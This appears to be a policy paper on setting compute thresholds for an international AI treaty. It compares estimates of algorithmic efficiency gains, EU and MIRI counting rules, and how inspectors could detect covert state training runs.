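Researchers measure this improvement as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, an almost threefold fall each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto a single scale and estimated a sixfold fall each year.

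Two later estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached an existing capability level with less compute than any earlier model. The newest estimate, from Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a best guess of tenfold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
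|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× | Over 2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models' benchmark scores | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 15 months |
| MIRI | Catch-up models, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16× to 60×, depending on the averaging method | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | A judgement based on earlier studies, with post-training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1 year |

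The estimates are less independent than they look, since Ho was also the lead author of the 2024 study and of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The data are also limited because most companies don't publish their training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. The benchmark study's estimate was fourfold a year when calibrated with Meta's Llama 2 models and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Ho mentions a criticism that could mean the 2024 study's rate is up to nine times too high.

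MIRI, a research institute whose staff wrote the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, favours strict limits, and a fast rate supports its case. But its method fits covert training better than the others do, because a state that wants to copy a capability others already have is in the same position as the catch-up developers MIRI studied. A state trying to get ahead of everyone would need new methods or much more compute.

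### Compute as a filter

The best objection is that no other measure does better before training begins. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", so it need not mark the exact point of danger. Erben and colleagues considered two alternatives. A threshold based on cost would need frequent adjustment, because the price of an operation falls about 1.35-fold a year, and developers disagree on which costs to count. Benchmarks need a finished model, which inspectors looking for a secret run do not have, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on them.

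This is a good defence of compute as the unit, but it does little to justify 10^25 or 10^26 as the threshold. A threshold can acceptably miss some dangerous models if somebody catches them later. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they answer the complaint that small models often outperform larger ones. The power works because companies put their models on the market, where officials can see what they do. Officials cannot designate a model that a state keeps secret, so inspectors would need a threshold that catches dangerous runs without a second check.

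### Counting rules for companies that file

A company that wants to obey the AI Act has to decide which operations count, and Recital 111 leaves the details open. In their study, Erben and colleagues propose rules to settle them:

- Compute counts if it changes the parameters of the final model, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state.
- The company estimates the total from its hardware and again from the model's design, and the regulator averages the two.
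- The company does not have to itemise operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

Post-training counts under these rules, but it can improve a model substantially while adding little to the total compute. In one experiment that the study cites, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after further training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. DeepSeek used roughly 20% of R1's compute for post-training, and Erben and colleagues admit they would not have predicted such a large share a year earlier.

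It is less clear whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. The recital counts it. Erben and colleagues advise leaving it out, because a developer can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. They would also leave out the compute used for failed experiments and for training helper models.

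Models built from other models raise a similar problem. If a developer assembles a model from several it has already trained, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, though they know of no evidence that anyone does. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The larger model's training does not count towards the smaller model's total, so that total may be a poor guide to what the smaller model can do.

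These exclusions are sensible compromises for a company that reports honestly, because the regulator can ask for more detail when a technique looks worrying and the product is available for testing. A state that wants to stay technically within a treaty would use the same exclusions to train with compute that doesn't count toward the threshold.

### Checking a declaration and finding a missing one

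A regulator can check a declared total by comparing the company's two estimates of training compute. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong, but the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

The company supplies both estimates, so false figures would pass if they agreed with each other. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing figures cannot expose fraud, because the regulator never sees the hardware. Cloud companies could supply independent records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, some cloud companies belong to the same firm as the developer, and a developer can split a run among several providers. If a state uses its own data centres, inspectors have no outside provider to ask for records.

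The timing of notices also depends on the company. It may plan the infrastructure for a large run 3 to 12 months ahead, design the model 1 to 3 months ahead, and commit its chips in the last two weeks. Erben and colleagues want the company to notify the regulator when it commits the chips, and to include their number and type, their expected utilisation and the planned duration of the run. A secret run goes through the same stages without any notice, so inspectors would have to detect the preparations from outside, while the state was still collecting chips and fitting out a building.

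For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues define the task as identifying everyone with access to a large cluster and making sure that none of them has released a model in the EU without telling the Commission. A state could train a model for its intelligence service and never release it. Most of the methods they suggest for this task would also fail against a state:

- Identity checks on cloud customers would not reach a government using its own chips.
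- A map of large clusters could start from public announcements, such as Meta's purchase of 350,000 H100s, but a secret programme makes none.
- Estimating a run's size from the model's benchmark scores requires access to the model.
- EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation by an employer, but in a secret state programme the employer is also the government.

Satellite images, energy monitoring and intelligence would still work to some degree. Erben and colleagues think such unilateral monitoring may suit only high-risk actors suspected of persistent false reporting, but treaty inspectors would have to start with it. The most thorough method in the study, chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read, needs technology that is not yet available.

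### Stricter definitions

Instead of copying the EU's definitions, a treaty could count every operation that a cluster performs, whatever the purpose. This would remove most of the arguments about synthetic data, failed experiments and component models. Erben and colleagues note that a hardware-based estimate captures all computation and can serve as a ceiling on what a company reports. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence goes further in one respect by setting a separate, lower limit for post-training.

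Counting all computation would include work that nobody wants to forbid. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^25 operations in 35 days even if it only answered chatbot questions, so inspectors would still have to separate training from ordinary use.

The stricter definition would make cheating at declared sites harder, so the objection holds for those sites. The definition doesn't help with undeclared sites, because their compute use isn't metered.

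### Thresholds that should rise and limits that should fall

Erben and colleagues want the EU threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute used for the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold has to rise too. Even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon cover too many models, since Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above it by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many older models. The EU dispute has therefore been about how far to raise it.

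A compute limit meant to stop a fixed level of capability has to fall as training methods improve. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that a cluster too small for monitoring will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks compute limits would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer chip could train such a model.

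The table starts both kinds of number at 10^25. It assumes that the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and shows the limit under the older and the newest estimates of efficiency gains.

| Years from the start | Threshold that follows the frontier | Limit for a fixed capability, at 3× a year | Limit for a fixed capability, at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
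| 2 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

After three years, the two numbers differ by a factor of about 2,500 on the older estimate and 90,000 on the newest. A run at the limit in the third column would need about 35 H100s for a year, while one at the limit in the last column would need a single H100. A tenfold yearly gain is unlikely to continue smoothly for that long, but the numbers would still separate quickly at half the pace.

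Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute grows faster than efficiency, but warned that the measurements were uncertain. They name efficiency growing faster than compute as one of two developments that could undermine a threshold that rises with the frontier. Their assumption holds if efficiency improves threefold a year. If Ho's best guess of tenfold is right, the assumption has already failed, and the EU would have a reason to lower its threshold too.

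A fixed capability may also become less dangerous over time as society builds defences, some of them with AI. Erben and colleagues give this as a reason to raise thresholds. If software companies have used AI to repair their code, a model that could once have broken into it is less of a threat. A treaty limit could then fall more slowly than the table suggests, or stay where it is for some kinds of harm. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because defences against biological weapons take longer to build.

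### Restricting research as well as compute

A treaty could also try to slow improvements in methods. The plan Barnett analyses restricts research that makes AI generally more capable or easier to train across scattered sites. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restriction like this to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Some evidence suggests that a limit on compute would by itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These are the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15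 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If developers could no longer train larger models, these benefits would stop growing.

However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extending the trend to 10^23. Ho also points out that models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. Work on data would be hard to restrict by treaty because much of it looks like ordinary software development. DeepSeek reports that the post-training of V4.1-Flash used better data and more practice tasks but no new algorithms.

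Inspectors would also have to verify the research ban. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is feasible while few people can advance the frontier. But a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research. If AI systems can do the research, interviews will also reveal much less.

Restrictions would slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If they cut the yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to threefold, a tenfold fall would take about two years instead of one. They would not undo methods that developers had published before the treaty was signed.

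### A fine and a secret programme

The last premise concerns what a developer gains by hiding. Suppose G is the gain from cheating, L the loss if inspectors find out, and p the probability that they do so in time to take the gain away. Cheating pays when:

**(1 − p) × G > p × L**

A company that skips an EU notice gains little, because the training run is legal anyway. It saves only the cost of compliance, which The Future Society put at about €820,000 for a model of 10^24 FLOP. Even with a 5% chance of discovery, a penalty of about €16 million is enough to make filing the better choice. The company also has to sell its model to earn anything from it, and a model on the market is hard to keep secret.

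A state that trains a model in breach of a treaty can use it without showing it to anyone. If the state values that model at $10 billion, a 5% chance of discovery would deter it only if the penalty exceeded $190 billion, whereas at a 90% chance a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million in chip rental, so a government could spend ten times as much to hide it and still spend far less than the model is worth to it.

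These figures assume that inspectors stop the run. If they discover it afterwards, the state still has its model, and cheating is worthwhile whenever G is greater than p × L. At a 90% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $11 billion to deter cheating, ten times what is needed when inspectors stop the run. Barnett thinks other states could never be sure that every copy was gone, since the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A model can also run on a few chips even if training it took 10,000 or more.

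Barnett also expects governments to prepare before a ban takes effect. They might stockpile unregistered chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A company can do little of this if its own government can demand its records.

A reporting threshold gives a state no reason to believe that anyone would find a covert training run, because it comes with no search for those who do not report. States do have more to lose than a fine. Discovery could bring sanctions, or lead rivals to abandon the treaty and start training themselves. A secret programme also needs people, and Barnett notes that other governments might notice if leading researchers disappeared into one. A government that finds the treaty intolerable can also leave it instead of cheating. All of this makes cheating less likely, but it depends on the state believing that somebody would find the run.

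### How far the argument reaches

The strongest part of the argument does not depend on any of the disputed estimates. Even if AI methods stopped improving, the rules attached to the 10^25 threshold would still specify what companies must report but give inspectors almost nothing to help them search for covert training.

The points about danger and revision depend on what a treaty is for. *A Narrow Path* would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, so it permits the DeepSeek models by design. Its inspectors could use a high threshold for some time, though better methods would gradually let developers reach the forbidden capabilities below it. A treaty meant to hold AI at its present level has no such margin, because V4.1-Flash shows that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already too high.

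Either 10^25 or 10^26 could still be the right figure for a treaty. Negotiators could arrive at either number by working back from a harm, as the IAEA's experts did with plutonium, but the argument gives no basis for choosing that harm. It is also unclear whether inspectors could enforce the lower limits the argument seems to require, since each reduction shrinks the hidden cluster they would have to find.

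Company filings could still help inspectors find covert training, whatever threshold the treaty uses, because each declared cluster accounts for some of the world's chips and leaves fewer to trace.

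## Keeping the familiar numbers or setting separate ones for verification

If company filings help inspectors, negotiators could adopt the domestic thresholds that already trigger those filings, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and spend their effort on other matters. They could also work out new figures for the treaty, as MIRI did for its 2025 draft.

### The case for the familiar numbers

Officials already know the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds, so a treaty that used them would extend familiar rules. A delegation that proposed 10^24 would have to explain at home why it wanted to forbid models trained with a tenth of the compute at which the EU requires notification.

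That political difficulty is real, although treaties have imposed limits below existing levels before. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships. Officials also know the figures as the points where a company files a notice, so they might think a ban at 10^25 is much milder than it is. They would still have to choose between two figures that differ tenfold.

The American figure of 10^26 also lost its federal backing when Biden's order was revoked, so American negotiators who offered it would be relying on state laws in California and New York. Experts had not settled on a figure either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which surveyed 166 experts in late 2024, reports that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

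A second advantage is that lawyers and engineers have already worked out how to define and measure training compute. *Beyond the threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a developer either has or has not performed 10^26 operations, whereas rules based on benchmarks or intentions leave room for dispute. This is true once everyone counts the same things, but Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, while an appendix to Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* counts it. Aguirre would trace the total back through every model that helped produce the training material, stopping only where a human had changed that material significantly. The same model could therefore be below 10^25 under one rule and above it under the other.

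Number formats cause a similar problem. Under MIRI's draft, a developer counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations would exceed the draft's 10^24 limit in 32-bit format but not in 8-bit format. Negotiators who copied a domestic threshold without its counting rules would end up with a different limit.

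High thresholds would also impose requirements on only a few major companies, which Aguirre counts as an advantage in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay. Under the low threshold in MIRI's draft, anyone who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must open all the code and data to inspectors, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. At the rental price Heim assumed, 10^22 FLOP costs about $12,500, which many university departments could afford. The draft allows exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but academic research on language models would need the inspectors' approval.

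This is a good reason to set a high threshold for filing. It is a weaker argument against a low detection target, because developers don't have to file anything when inspectors look for smaller hidden sites. The filing burden may also spread, as forecasts put more than a hundred models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, rules based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date.

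Larger training runs are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect only the search for hidden chips to become unworkable as the threshold falls.

That argument favours a high limit, and 10^27 more than 10^26. It doesn't favour 10^25, since a run of that size already fits in a site below the detection floor. A high limit also has a side effect. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report points out that if inspectors watch only the largest data centres, anyone who wants to cheat has a reason to spread the work over smaller ones.

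### MIRI's own figures

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the main proposal that sets its own thresholds and explains them. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would approve and monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and ban larger ones.

People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, whatever their size. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and thought it impossible to stop people from using the downloadable ones. The draft instead limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to post-train R1, about eight times that limit. But in the experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a small model improved greatly at mathematics with 2% more compute. For a model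 of R1's size, 2% would be about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which the draft allows.

The draft also gives each state 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

MIRI defends its FLOP figures in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Its main reason for caution is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research. Formulas known as scaling laws predict how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows, but a forecaster would still have to work out what a given error rate means for the model's real-world abilities. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

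MIRI calls its ban a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement. The 10^22 threshold is a further gamble that illegal research would not make unmonitored runs dangerous. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It did not think the models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

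Uncertainty and caution support a low limit, but they support 10^23 as much as 10^24. The notes to the draft give a more specific reason for 10^24, which is that it is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art. The EU also seems to have set its threshold just below the training compute of a well-known model. MIRI has the better reason for doing so, because public use of a model without catastrophe is some evidence that its training compute was safe with the methods of its time, though this evidence weakens as methods improve.

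MIRI allowed for that improvement. It expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. It cited the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but noted that recent data suggested a faster fall. After two years at the older rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that took 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, it would match one that took 10^26. So a negotiator who thought 10^25 was the right level for a ban in late 2025 should want one close to 10^24 by late 2027, unless limits on research had slowed progress by then.

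MIRI also considered how easily inspectors could enforce the thresholds. It agrees that 100,000 chips and a 10^26 run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips and a 10^24 run, but says it has "chosen not to prioritize this consideration very much". That is defensible for a treaty limit, since an enforceable limit is of little use if it permits the dangerous models it is meant to prevent. However, the draft does not turn its limits into a detection target with a size, a deadline and a probability of detection.

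### Sixteen chips

The 16-H100 rule is meant to partly make up for this. MIRI calculates that a cluster of that size, the largest that could go unregistered, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The calculation is correct. The draft rates an H100 at 989 × 10^12 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16 per second. At that speed, 10^24 operations take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days. No cluster trains at full speed, but the notes to the draft assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50% utilisation, which halves it, so the time is the same. With 16-bit numbers and a third of peak speed, the run would take six years.

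The same cluster would reach the draft's other thresholds much sooner:

| Threshold in MIRI's draft | Rule above it | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 730 days |

MIRI accepts that people could pass 10^22 on unregistered chips. For the main ban, it argues that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that somebody might notice it. This argument fails for the post-training limit, which the owner of an unregistered cluster could break in ten and a half weeks if the model fit in the cluster's memory.

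MIRI also admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". In the notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues rate sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower number would be even harder to enforce, and partly because few private individuals own that many. They might have chosen a lower number if safety were the only concern. An earlier version of the treaty accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a note to Article II of that version says that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

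Scher and colleagues rely largely on each state's own authorities to find small clusters. Officials could require owners to report, check chip distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send the police to suspicious sites. These methods could work well against a company or a rich enthusiast. Scher and colleagues recognise that a state might deliberately undermine its own search, and in that case they rely on intelligence agencies and on inspections that one party can demand of another. The 16-chip rule is therefore closer to a reporting threshold than to a detection target. A government enforces it on its own residents, but other governments can expect to find the sites it hides only if those sites are hundreds of times larger.

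In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition of a cluster in its draft agreement, which had measured clusters only by speed, as it explains in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A MIRI researcher had reviewed published experiments on training over ordinary internet connections and built a simulator to extend their results to larger scales. The work suggested that somebody could spread a forbidden run over many small clusters, each below the registration threshold. The draft already prohibited this, but the owner of a single cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

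Under the amendment, a state must also register any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the chips are slow. By MIRI's estimate, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model at the scale of today's largest and makes the evader use five times as many sites. The evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit every one. If inspectors had a one in 10,000 chance of finding each of 20,000 sites, and the chances were independent, they would have about a 14% chance of finding none.

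These figures come from a simulation of training at scales nobody has tried, and they describe very large runs. A run just above the draft's limit needs far fewer chips. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, about 130 H100s would finish it in 90 days, ignoring any loss from slow connections, and they would fit in nine unregistered sites. The amendment makes a run at today's frontier much harder to hide, but does little about a run just above the limit.

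### Limits on speed or on chips

MIRI's 16-H100 rule limits a cluster's speed, which inspectors can check by counting chips. But the speed limit has to be low enough that a cluster just under it would take a long time to reach the limit on total compute. The table shows how long a cluster just below each speed threshold would take to reach the matching total, running at full speed with 16-bit numbers.

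| Rule | Speed threshold | Total compute threshold | Time to reach the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (reporting) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 12 days |
| *A Narrow Path* (licence) | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* (ban) | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years |
| MIRI's draft (ban) | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |

The cluster threshold in Biden's order did not need to be low enough to catch every large training run, because companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if their cluster was just below 10^20 FLOP/s. Inspectors looking for a hidden run have no such report, so they need a speed threshold low enough that any cluster below it would take years to train a dangerous model. Both treaty plans include such a threshold.

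Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s limits how fast a finished model may run, so it is a different kind of rule from the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, although Koopmanschap and Barten list the two together. *How to not build AGI* applies the cap to the rate of computation behind a model's outputs. Inspectors could not check compliance just by counting the chips in a building, because a large data centre may run thousands of small models at once.

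Aguirre proposes building the limits into the chips, so that a chip could connect only to approved chips or would stop working when its licence expired. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version, and that enforcement would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, citing an estimate that controls able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Until then, enforcing a limit on computing speed depends on finding the data centres that exceed it.

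A fixed limit on computing speed also becomes stricter as hardware improves. Aguirre warns that it would apply to smaller and smaller clusters and eventually to single chips. A limit on the number of chips becomes looser instead. If a treaty allowed 10,000 chips of any kind, an owner who replaced H100s with Google's TPUv7 would more than double the cluster's speed and stay within the limit. MIRI avoids this by counting in H100-equivalents.

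States could also match the chip limit to what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could first declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, within ten days, then those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. Each step would give intelligence services time to improve their search. Scher and colleagues point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. But the delay also gives a state more time to move chips into secret sites. A state that planned to cheat with 5,000 chips would have at least 40 days before it had to declare them.

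### One threshold for declarations and another for the ban

Several plans combine a low threshold for declarations or licences with a high one for the ban. Under Aguirre's plan, companies would report the compute used for every model above the lower threshold, first in quarterly reports and later with cryptographic proof.

*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's essay and MIRI's draft all set the ban at a hundred times the lower threshold. This gap helps inspectors who have found a site but can't measure its past use precisely. Suppose they discover 100,000 undeclared H100s that have been training at a third of peak speed for 30 days. The total is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, though the owner might argue that it is half that. Under a plan with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^27, either total would clearly breach the duty to declare. The run would need another ten months to reach the ban, so the other parties would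 have time to act.

The lower threshold does not help anyone find the site, because a state willing to break the ban would also be willing to skip the declaration.

The best use of the familiar number, 10^25, is as a treaty's threshold for declarations. National offices could pass on the notices they already collect, much as Belfield proposes. The EU's definitions would suit declarations because companies would still be reporting their own compute. Negotiators could still set the ban higher or lower, and would then need to decide how small a hidden cluster inspectors must be able to find.

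### An illustrative detection target

One way to calculate that size is the IAEA's method, which starts from a harm and works back to a quantity, a deadline and a probability. The following example is only an illustration with assumed inputs.

Negotiators first have to assume how much compute a state would need to train a model that the treaty is meant to prevent. Suppose they agree on 10^25 FLOP.

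Next they lower the target to leave a margin. If the compute requirement falls threefold between annual reviews, they have to divide the target by three. A state might also do half the training at a declared site, where instruments are too imprecise to detect it, so they divide by a further two. The inspectors must then look for hidden runs of about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the original figure.

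They also need to assume how fast the hidden chips work. The IAEA assumes a well-prepared state, so the example uses MIRI's figures of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, at which an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 per day. The size of the cluster then follows from the time allowed for detection:

**hidden chips to find = compute requirement ÷ margin ÷ (operations per chip per day × days allowed)**

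A cluster of about 210 H100s would finish the run in 90 days, so inspectors would have to find it within that time. A state willing to take a year could use 53 chips, which would give inspectors four times as long to find a cluster a quarter of the size. The table repeats the calculation for three assumptions about the compute requirement.

| Assumed requirement for a model of concern | Hidden run to detect, after the margin | H100s to find within 90 days | H100s to find within a year |
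|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 21 | 5 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 210 | 53 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,100 | 530 |

All of these clusters are below the detection floor of about 10,000 H100s. Without the margin, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need about 12,900 chips, just above the floor. The American figure therefore looks enforceable only if negotiators ignore better algorithms and cheating at declared sites.

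The target also needs a probability of detection. If a state hides its whole cluster in one building and inspectors choose buildings at random, they have to visit 90% of the possible buildings for a 90% chance of finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW, the power of about 100 H100s. For the 210-chip target, inspectors might therefore have to visit 9,000 to 27,000 sites in 90 days, and they would still miss a cluster in an ordinary warehouse. Random visits cannot meet such a target, so inspectors would need chip records, informants or intelligence to shorten the list.

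The number of chips depends far more on the assumed requirement than on the other inputs. It would drop by a factor of about three if the negotiators expected the requirement to fall tenfold each year instead of threefold, and by a factor of four if they allowed a year instead of 90 days. Raising the assumed requirement from 10^24 to 10^26 would increase the number a hundredfold, from a cluster that fits in a small room to one that draws about 2 MW.

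The IAEA's experts could start from bombs that had exploded, and their critics could point to smaller bombs that had also exploded. Nobody has an agreed example of an AI model of concern, least of all a superintelligence. For a narrower harm, negotiators could get a firmer figure by testing which existing models give novices real help in making a pathogen and taking the lowest training compute among those that do. That figure would be an upper bound on the compute required.

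The example also makes MIRI's 16-chip rule look more reasonable. Sixteen H100s running for 90 days correspond to a requirement of about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the draft's ban at 10^24. The rule fits MIRI's view of the danger, although MIRI doubts that anyone could enforce it reliably.

Negotiators can also start from what inspectors can find and work back to a threshold. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at the same speed perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, and multiplying by the margin of six gives about 1.9 × 10^27. If a state does nothing to disguise its sites, inspectors using existing public methods could expect to catch a year-long run in time only if a model of concern needs at least that much compute. That is nearly twice the highest ban threshold in any of the treaty plans.
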